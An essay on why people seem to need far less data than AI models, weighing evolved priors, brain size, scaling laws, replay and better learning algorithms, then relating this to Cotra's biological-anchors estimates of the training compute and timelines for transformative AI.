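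School seems to be an exception. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. Some of the studies compared people who went to school before and after a government raised the school-leaving age, so the difference in their scores is unlikely to arise only because cleverer people choose to stay at school.

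But a broad rise in scores could be the sum of many cases of near transfer, rather than far transfer. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sorting things into abstract categories, and many intelligence tests draw on these skills. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary supports this explanation. They used the scores of about 1,100 Scots at ages 11 and 70, and found that the data fitted best if education had improved particular skills and not the general factor *g*.

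School also lasts much longer than most training programmes. Suppose a school year contains 1,000 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. A 20-hour course that worked equally well per hour would raise it by 0.02 to 0.1 points, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. The results on brain training therefore rule out only quick ways to become a better learner.

The lack of far transfer is only weak evidence against general-purpose learning. A person could use the same procedure to learn chess and Chinese without the chess helping with the Chinese, because the two skills have almost no content in common. The results do count against the idea that a few weeks of practice can noticeably improve the learning procedure itself.

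### What people learn quickly, slowly and hardly at all

People learn quickly when they can apply what they already know to a new situation. They can learn a new video game in minutes, even one made of plain blocks, as long as it has objects and consistent rules. Monkeys can learn to use familiar patterns of neural activity for a new purpose within hours.

Learning is slow when the learner doesn't yet have the necessary ideas or activity patterns. Monkeys need days to develop new activity patterns, and children need years of teaching to learn to read or do calculus. Teachers help partly by dividing a subject into steps, so that each lesson requires only a little that is new to the pupil. Few people would reach calculus without such a sequence, which took generations of mathematicians and teachers to work out.

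People can hardly learn some tasks at all. Nobody could memorise the lamp's million settings if the rule had no pattern, and even the designers of Dubey's game almost failed to beat the version with scrambled controls. Monkeys' failure to reverse their sequences of brain activity may be a similar case, although longer training could change that.

The general-purpose view predicts that people can learn almost anything that has a pattern, given enough time, and learn faster when they have learned something similar before. This fits most of the evidence, but it does little to explain why people depend so much on teaching for the subjects they learn slowly.

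The specialised view predicts that people will be quick at tasks that resemble ancestral problems. A game about climbing and avoiding enemies does resemble them, so success at such games is consistent with the view. Reading and calculus are harder for it to explain, because millions of people learn them and the view did not predict that they could.

The third view, in which inborn signals and culture guide a general learner, predicts the whole pattern best, mainly because of its claim that culture lets people master unfamiliar subjects slowly, through lessons that earlier generations developed. The experiments give much less support to its claims about inborn signals. Dubey's players had about the same reason to finish either version, and the monkeys could earn rewards with both kinds of mapping. Motivation therefore can't explain the large differences in how fast they learned, which depended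 on what they could already do.

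## Why people need less data than AI systems

Sutskever thinks people learn from less data than AI models because they have a better way of learning, while others credit their priors. To judge either explanation, we need to know how large the gap is. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, the total is

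2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words,

which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model handles as one unit.) He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but that is the top of the range. A model trained on 200 trillion tokens has read a million times as much as an adult has heard and read, and one trained on 10 trillion has read 50,000 times as much.

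In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche reports that several open models were trained on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio 75,000 to 200,000. A token is usually a bit shorter than an English word, so counting both sides in words would lower all these ratios by about a quarter.

### What the comparisons leave out

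Driving is the other common example. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, so the ratio of the cars' experience to the teenager's depends greatly on whether we count the teenager's life before driving.

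| Comparison | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 200 million words | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1 million |
| Language plus Patel's allowance for the senses | 10 to 200 billion tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50 to 20,000 |
| Driving practice only | 20 hours | 6.7 to 330 million hours | 330,000 to 17 million |
| All waking hours up to age 16 | 93,000 hours | 6.7 to 330 million hours | 70 to 3,600 |

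The driving figures are rough in other ways too. Most fleet miles are uneventful, and a company may train on only a small part of them. The companies also want cars that crash much less often than teenagers do.

The language ratio compares how much language each learner takes in. It doesn't measure sample efficiency, because some of a model's trillions of training tokens go toward learning the many things it knows that people don't. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that anyone alive could match even a poor language model from 2024 on breadth of knowledge.

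A fairer test is to give a model about as much text as a child hears. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of web text, making 960 passes through it in total, and combined their predictions. The combined models correctly answered 49% of an easy set of school science questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. They are still very far from a 12-year-old's command of language. So a gap remains even when the amount of text is similar, though the 12-year-old has also learned from seeing, moving and interacting with parents.

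### Evolved priors and earlier experience

If evolved priors explain the gap, people should lose much of their advantage where those priors don't help, and a machine with similar priors should learn about as fast as a person. Both happened in the experiments with simple video games. Knoche relies heavily on how much players slowed down without the usual visual clues, but they may have learned their priors in childhood.

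The best evidence against this explanation is the size of the genome. As Patel points out, it is far too small to store a trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The result about Solomonoff induction that Ebtekar and colleagues discuss makes this more precise by limiting how far an ideal general learner can fall behind one that starts with the genome's 6.2 billion bits of information. It could do one bit worse per token for at most about 6.2 billion tokens, or a tenth of a bit worse for at most about 62 billion. Both are under 1% of 10 trillion tokens.

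Real networks may need much more data than an ideal learner to make up for the same missing information. If so, the way they learn is part of the reason they need more data than people do. Evolution may also have given people priors that mainly save computation. An ideal learner has unlimited computation, so it would not need that saving.

Engineers have tried to install broad priors in language models with little compute. One method, pre-pretraining, trains a model to predict artificial data before it sees any text. Knoche cites an experiment with neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. Models that first learned to predict these grids later predicted text up to about 6% better. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced most of this gain. They then changed the random starting values of the network's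 token representations. This helped the ordinary model more than the pre-pretrained one, and the difference between them disappeared.

Stern and colleagues also tested whether artificial data helps when total computation is fixed. A model trained on both artificial data and text never predicted text better than one trained only on text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and training had to repeat them. When the artificial data came with extra computation, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but not at a billion. This fits the idea that priors matter most to a learner with as little language as a child. But the gains were small, and nobody has yet found an artificial prior that cuts the data needed by a factor of a thousand.

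Earlier life experience better explains why teenagers learn to drive quickly. Knoche says the teenager has had nearly two decades of pre-training and only needs to be "fine-tuned on driving". If he is right, people should learn quickly only when a task resembles what they already know, and a well-trained model should learn new tasks quickly too. But earlier experience can't explain the language ratio, because that ratio already counts every word a person has encountered since birth.

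In his reply to Knoche, Byrnes agrees that the usual driving comparison is unfair, but argues that nobody can take a generic learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then give it 30 hours at the wheel and get a human-level driver. If somebody could, he says, they would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing.

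Knoche answered that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The program would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. His guess doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, because two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours of practice at the task itself, whereas the teenager spends the years before the lessons doing other things. Knoche also agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that transfers to new situations.

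### Sight, sound and touch

Children receive much more than words. LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old's optic nerves have delivered over a petabyte of data, 57 times as much as a text of 10 trillion tokens. Knoche thinks he overestimated the signal. Knoche uses a measured rate of about 10 bits a second for each nerve fibre, and counts the second eye as adding only 20%, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. Up to the age of 12, that gives

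1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 × 200,000,000 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

At 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On these figures, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model, so there is no human advantage in data efficiency to explain.

People who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at things that directly need a missing sense. Gwern notes that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is often normal. If people learned so well because their senses supply so much data, these people should learn much less. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%, though he says he did not check these numbers and that people dispute how to calculate them.

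This is a very strong objection to explanations based on the quantity of sensory data, but a weaker one to the claim that people need some sensory data. If vision and hearing supply 99.5% of the total, a deafblind child still receives about 1.2 × 10^13 bits by the age of 12, mainly through touch. That is about a thirteenth of the model's text, a much smaller gap than 50,000 to 1. Some deafblind people also saw and heard in infancy. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both senses at 19 months.

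However, most sensory data is repetitive. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. Gwern points out that attempts to measure the useful content of an image usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that models trained on pictures as well as text have not improved much faster with more data than models trained on text alone. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the images and video that developers use to train frontier models.

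Patel extends the argument to language, saying that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. This is less convincing, because a child who grows up among fluent signers may see nearly as much language as other children hear.

Children can partly choose what they learn from, so the quality of their data may matter more than the quantity. Suppose a learner has to find the unknown point at which a rule splits the numbers from 1 to 1,000. A learner who can ask about any number halves the range each time and needs 10 questions. One who gets random examples needs 1,500 on average to see the two numbers on either side of the split. In principle, choosing well could therefore explain a very large gap in how much data people and AI systems need. But Gwern observes that children choose badly. They watch the same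 video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game they seem to act mostly at random.

### Brain size and the scaling laws

Larger networks usually learn more from each example. According to Patel, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a current frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Knoche thinks size is an important part of why people need less data. Evolution could make brains bigger, but it couldn't give people much more data, because lives are short.

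He thinks size matters most for self-driving cars. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters. The brain has 3,000 times as many synapses. Mental simulation is a less likely explanation here, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulations of the road.

Researchers can estimate how much data a larger model would save by using a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error depends on its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, the "Chinchilla" law:

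L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a limited amount of each.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, a small percentage increase in either one lowers the loss by the same amount. This means that

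a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

so the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters the size penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without raising the loss, and the model needs less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the 2022 values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give 7.1. Another fit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), gives 6.2, with a = 0.351 and b = 0.459. Patel, who makes this argument in his essay, says the factor is about 10. His conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right, because dividing 50,000 by 7 still leaves about 7,000. With the 2024 values, a model 20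 times larger would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4, which is less than an infinitely large model would.

The calculation assumes that the developer has divided the computation between model size and data in the best way, but many developers deliberately train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data, so its size penalty is much larger than its data penalty. According to the formula, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 80 times less data using the 2022 values, or 170 times less using the 2024 ones. For models like this, size explains much more of the gap than Patel's figure suggests, but a ratio of several hundred remains.

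The limit also holds only if the law applies to a learner like the brain, which is far outside the range where researchers fitted it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has over 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of these models has parameters, and 1/25 as much text as the smallest data set. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with very few tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these runs had under 0.4 tokens per parameter, while a person has about 0.000002 words per synapse.

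In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, about as much language as one person encounters. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, which should never happen under the Chinchilla law. The larger model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details of its training text. When the researchers penalized large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, larger models did better again, and the part of the error due to limited model size shrank with an exponent of about 1 instead of 0.34. The benefit of extra parameters therefore depends heavily on the training method.

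This result still does not support size as the main explanation. According to the new curve, even an infinitely large model would do only as well as the best standard model with 2.3 times the data. But the largest model in these experiments was tens of thousands of times smaller than the brain. Gwern speculates that enormous networks, trained in very large steps on small and varied data sets, would perform poorly for most of training and then move to a different kind of solution that generalises as people do. If that happened, we could not use a curve fitted to ordinary training to draw conclusions about brains. Gwern proposes testing the idea on models with several trillion parameters.

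Another difficulty is that the scaling law predicts loss, and people don't seem to reach a low loss. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people can, although people are far better at nearly everything else. A calculation of how much data a model needs "to keep the same loss" may therefore leave out whatever makes people good learners.

Biological evidence also counts against the size explanation. Gwern mentions that people can do surprisingly well after losing half their brain early in childhood, and that ravens and parrots are remarkably clever despite their tiny brains. If data needs depended mainly on the number of synapses, we should see much larger differences between large and small brains.

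### Replay and mental simulation

A learner can also get more from each experience by revisiting it or imagining what might have happened instead. Knoche thinks brains do this much better than language models. His best examples are programs that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each. It predicted the results of possible moves before choosing one, and kept reanalysing its old games as it improved. Its average score was 2.4 times the human score.

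That average includes some very poor results. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the games, but in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against a human baseline of about 70,000. Another program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, practised only in its own simulation, and then managed to mine diamonds in the real game.

These programs show that computation can replace much real experience. If people gain their advantage in the same way, most of their learning should come from events they remember or imagine. Byrnes objects that replay mostly takes the place of new experience, because someone who replays an embarrassing memory or plays chess in his head is not paying much attention to the world. For the same reason, he thinks we should not say that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from 100 games just because it could have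 simulated the other 40 million internally.

A rough calculation supports Byrnes. Eighteen years contain about 570 million seconds, including sleep. Someone who replayed language the whole time, at ten words a second, would get through 5.7 billion words. That is 28 times what the person heard and read, but 10 trillion tokens is still about 1,750 times more. Replay could close the gap only if it ran thousands of times faster than speech. One reader suggested that people might run unconscious simulations orders of magnitude faster than real events, but Byrnes replied that he does not find this plausible.

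Developers of language models can already use a simple kind of replay by training on the same text again. Stern and colleagues cite research in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

### A better learning algorithm

The remaining explanation, Sutskever's, is that people have a better learning procedure. If so, engineers who found that procedure should be able to train a machine on roughly as much data as a child gets, without copying the child's evolved priors or building something as large as a brain.

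Recent work on small data sets shows that ordinary training methods waste data. Kim and colleagues heavily penalized large weights and averaged the predictions of separately trained models, a technique called ensembling. Their best ensemble did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the data, and they estimate that this approach could raise that figure to at most 5.2.

Mandal and colleagues went further by saving many versions of each model during training. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps so that each version reached a somewhat different solution. They trained each new version to match the previous version's predictions as well as the text. Finally, they used some extra text to decide how much weight to give each version's predictions. They estimate that a baseline model would need 12.9 times as much data to reach the same loss.

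None of this required knowledge of grammar or objects, so better general methods clearly can reduce the need for data. But dividing the original range of 50,000 to 1 million by 12.9, and then by 7.1 for unlimited size, still leaves a gap of about 550 to 11,000. This understates the gap, because the two savings overlap and the first was measured only on very small data sets.

The best argument against the idea that people have a better learning algorithm than AI systems is that nobody has found one despite decades of trying. Gwern points out that researchers have proposed many learning rules that brain cells could plausibly carry out, and that these have at best matched backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". If O'Reilly's theory of the cortex is right, it is also evidence against a superior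 human algorithm.

But a learning rule is only one part of a learning system. Byrnes accepts that it is coherent to describe the brain as an extremely large language model whose size explains its data efficiency. He rejects this description because people learn continually, plan with a model of the world and, unlike language models, do not learn by directly copying the outputs of others. He also thinks the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

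Knoche concludes that priors, size and model-based learning explain most of the gap, and that familiar methods can mostly close the rest, usually by using more computation. His list of missing pieces includes world models, replay and continual learning, so it overlaps a lot with Byrnes's. Much of their disagreement is about whether combining these pieces would take ordinary engineering or the discovery of a new kind of algorithm. Knoche is right that the most extreme ratios are unfair. But he doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes to the language gap, and the factors we can estimate don't account for a 50,000-fold difference.

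### Learning a new skill after pre-training

Patel argues that a model that has finished pre-training doesn't learn new skills about as quickly as an educated adult, though it should if pre-training is the equivalent of evolution and childhood. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even for formatting documents in Word. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, it may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

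Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on text about mathematics. Its average score on three sets of maths problems rose from 24% to 31% after 4 billion tokens and to 39% after 73 billion. With their improved methods, eight copies trained on the same 4 billion tokens scored 41% together. This is a big improvement in efficiency, but at Patel's rate a person would need 20 childhoods to hear or read 4 billion words. The comparison is a little unfair to current AI, because the model was small and learned from web pages rather than a well-designed course.

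A stronger objection appears in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of Patel's essay started by the user crescit_eundo. One commenter argues that the fair comparison is with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its prompt without changing its parameters. This can take one or a few examples, and the commenter says it works well even for new programming languages. Knoche similarly argues that a frontier model can often use a new notation after seeing it once, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual.

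He also cites ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which a model must work out an abstract rule from very little information. He thinks the results suggest that models need fewer examples as their pre-training improves, and are approaching human efficiency. But developers can also raise scores by training on many similar puzzles, which is the problem Chollet warned about.

The objection is right about the early stages of learning. A programmer who reads the manual for a new language and writes a first program is doing much the same thing as a model with that manual in its prompt, and both rely on the languages they already know. For this kind of task, Patel's 100 professors are a poor comparison. The companies are paying for reliability in a commercial product, so their spending isn't good evidence of the minimum number of examples a model needs.

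In-context learning is much less like the months that follow, when the programmer remembers yesterday's mistakes and gradually becomes an expert. The model's parameters stay the same, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. Even within one long conversation, as the Hacker News commenter admits, models become less reliable as the prompt fills up. A model has to change its parameters to acquire lasting expertise, and that kind of learning still takes so many examples.

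A direct test would use a skill absent from the models' training data. Researchers could give people and models the same textbook and exercises, then compare them after an hour and after several months. If the models kept up only in the first hour, Patel would be right about expertise and his critics would be right about first lessons. If they kept up throughout, most of the human advantage would come from what people had learned or inherited before the test.

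## How the answer changes estimates of training compute

If people inherit part of their ability to learn, an AI forecaster has to estimate how much computation a machine needs to make up for that inheritance. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She considered six possible answers, each based on a biological quantity, and gave each a weight.

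| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | What it assumes about human learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | A good learning procedure can get nearly everything else from one life's experience |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15–20% | Feedback within seconds or minutes can teach the important abilities |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Evolution had to find something essential, but it fits in 750 million bytes |
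| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Some important abilities need feedback over hours |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15–20% | Learning efficiently is itself an ability that evolution tuned over whole lives |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Finding a human-like learner takes as much computation as natural selection used |

The medians come from Cotra's text. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives 10^32 for the short horizon, 10^37 for the long horizon and 10^33 for the genome. It lists weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, while Marius Hobbhahn's table in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists 20% for the short and 15% for the long. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

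In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra said that her biological anchors model's estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude. She combined them with forecasts of compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress to reach a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that she moved the median to 2040 in August 2022.

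### From one childhood to all of evolution

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra needed to know how fast the brain computes. She relied on a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the whole brain was about 10^15 FLOP per second, which allows between half an operation and 100 operations for each signal. Cotra assumed that people take about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach their peak productivity, so the total is

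10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

She did not think this would be enough for a machine. She multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, for these reasons:

- AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. By her count, the language model GPT-3 had read for about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft*, had played for 10,000.
- She expected a transformative model to do about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. Larger neural networks also need more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises training compute about a hundredfold.
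- Human inventions tend to be much less efficient than their natural counterparts, especially in the energy it takes to manufacture them, and she thought training was more like manufacturing a brain than running one.
- Babies may have "baked-in priors" about faces, language and physics, which a machine would need extra computation to acquire.

This gave a median of 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and partly discounted values up to 10^27. This raised the median to 10^28, or 10,000 times the brain's computation.

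Only one of her reasons directly concerns inborn knowledge, and she expected it to add only somewhat more computation. But the amount of data AI systems need also depends on what evolution supplied. If people need less data than AI systems because they have a better learning procedure, engineers who found it could remove much of the factor of 1,000. But the factor could be far too small if the reason is evolved priors that are hard to copy.

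The neural network anchors combine the brain's speed with the data that artificial networks need. Cotra assumed a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. The model's effective horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that is learning to run a company might have to wait for years. If training takes about one horizon of experience per parameter, a horizon of 32 seconds gives

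10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 10^32 FLOP.

A horizon of nine hours gives about 10^35 FLOP, and a horizon of a year gives about 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's medians differ somewhat because she used a more detailed rule for the data and a range of values for every quantity. She gave weight to horizons of a year or more because natural selection acts on how animals fare over whole generations, and she thought it had probably tuned their ability to learn in this way. For the genome anchor, she used horizons averaging about five years but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The same simple calculation gives about 10^33 FLOP for that anchor.

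The evolution anchor has its own derivation. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 600 million years, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. She guessed that 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment, and that the average one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Large brains make little difference to the total. All the people alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than the worms' 10^25, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people. Cotra had not investigated these estimates thoroughly, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10^40, but a sixfold correction hardly matters when the anchors are so far apart.

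### Two years or twenty

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and compute in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach each anchor at that rate. The last column adds the effect of better algorithms, because all the anchors assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Years from September 2025, with 2020 algorithms | Years with algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020 |
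|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 6 | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10 | 4 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 11 | 5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 16 | 8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 20 | 10 |

The threefold rate comes from Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on Epoch's figures. Over five years, that rate makes each unit of computation 3^5 = 243 times as effective, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After 2025, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. Alexander's figure is 10.7 because he expects the amount of computation to grow more slowly. At that rate, the evolution anchor would be 12 years away instead of 10.

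Cotra had expected much slower algorithmic progress, about 1.3-fold a year, which Alexander thinks was her most important mistake. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model in 2025, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The last column is least believable for the anchors that require the most computation. Researchers measured the threefold rate on the kinds of model that companies train, and a better way to train a language model does not reduce the computation needed to simulate 10^21 worms. Even if the threefold rate did apply, the growth in computation could not last. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, 10^41 FLOP would cost 10^24 dollars. She thought prices might eventually fall by a factor of a million,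 but the bill would still be 10^18 dollars, about 10,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. So nobody could pay to train a machine that had to repeat evolution with anything like the algorithms of 2020.

The choice of anchor therefore matters a great deal at the extremes but much less in the middle. Alexander reports that the model's dates barely change if we remove every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Hobbhahn doubled the weight on the lifetime anchor, halved it on the evolution anchor and nearly eliminated the genome anchor. He also assumed smaller models and faster algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median from about 2052 to about 2041.

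Alexander also argues that we can rule out the short horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and this has not transformed the world. But the length of a task is not the same as Cotra's effective horizon. She thought abilities learned from quick feedback might carry over to longer tasks, just as someone who can write a good next sentence may be able to write an essay. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now work for hours, that is evidence for short training horizons.

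### Searching, engineering and copying

If human learning is specialised and depends on evolved priors, a machine would need as much compute as evolution used to produce them (an estimated 10^41 FLOP) only if it had to repeat evolution's search. Engineers could instead write the priors themselves, or the machine could use human data to copy what the priors produce.

Even a new search could take much less compute than evolution's did. Natural selection gets very little information from each life, since an animal with an excellent brain may still drown before it has any young. Engineers could use smaller populations and clearer measures of success. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), calls the evolution anchor "very conservative" because machine learning progresses much faster than this kind of trial and error. The genome anchor shows how large the reduction could be. It also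 assumes that a machine must search for something evolution found, but with efficient training methods and a compact design. Its median estimate is about 30 million times lower than the evolution anchor's.

Cotra doubted that engineers could design anything so compact. She reasoned that if they could, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost only a few million dollars, yet nobody had done it by 2020. An ordinary network with one-hour horizons would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same task, or $200 million at her prices, so it was less surprising that nobody had trained one.

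Engineers can easily reproduce what evolution built when they understand how it works. Natural selection took a very long time to produce the desert ant's ability to find its way home, but a programmer can write the same calculation in a few lines of code. The designers of convolutional networks built useful assumptions about images into them. But nobody can write down everything people know about faces or other minds, and decades of attempts to program common sense by hand have not produced a general AI.

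The third way is to copy people's priors, which affect what they write, draw and film. For example, writers believe that hidden objects still exist, so a character who puts a key in a drawer usually finds it there later. A model can learn this pattern from stories whether the writers' belief came from their genes or their childhood.

We can estimate what this costs. An ideal general learner that lacked all the genome's information could predict a tenth of a bit worse per token for at most about 62 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for a model with a trillion parameters, that much extra text costs

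6 × 10^12 × 6.2 × 10^10 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

If a real network needed a thousand times as much text to catch up, training would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than the largest training run of 2025. This estimate is very rough and covers only inherited information that helps to predict text. But it is about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, even though it assumes that every bit of the genome is useful.

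Copying is limited because text contains much of what people know but much less information about how their brains learned it. A model could absorb thousands of solved problems without acquiring the procedure that lets a student improve after trying one. So copying works best if evolution mainly gave people knowledge, as the specialised view holds, and may not work as well if evolution mainly gave them a powerful way to learn. Specialised human learning could therefore make it easier to build AI with modest computation, provided that people have left records of what the specialised parts do.

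If humans mainly inherited a learning procedure from evolution, engineers have to find that procedure. Cotra doubted that they could design it by hand. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes a small adjustment to the network after each batch of examples, and its sample efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades. She therefore expected developers to use meta-learning, which uses an ordinary training method to find a model that has its own, better way of learning.

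Byrnes disagrees in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He compares the genome to the program that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Engineers therefore take the role of evolution, just as the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without repeating the evolution of flight. He argues that automated search works well for producing extremely complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take much more compute to run and, he thinks, work by a few simple principles. People also invented every major learning algorithm now in use.

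That history is good evidence that people can invent learning algorithms, but it doesn't show whether they will find one as good as the brain's. Language models are also a partial counterexample. Ordinary pre-training gave them a procedure for picking up a new notation from a prompt, which nobody wrote, using a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution required. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in some sense while it processes a text, but he doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general AI, because the model doesn't retain what it works out. Cotra's view looks better for the first hour of learning a skill, and Byrnes's objection is more serious for the months after that.

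If the third view of human learning is right, a machine also needs suitable inborn signals. Suppose there are 30 signals, each with 10 possible settings. If engineers can test one signal at a time, they need about 300 runs. At 10^24 FLOP each, the runs total 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the largest single run of 2025. But if the signals only work in exactly the right combination, there are 10^30 combinations to try, and a blind search would take far more compute than the whole of evolution. Rediscovering the settings could therefore take little compute or an impossibly large amount, depending on whether each one helps by itself. Natural selection improves things gradually, which suggests that many of them do.

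### Would evolution's computation be enough?

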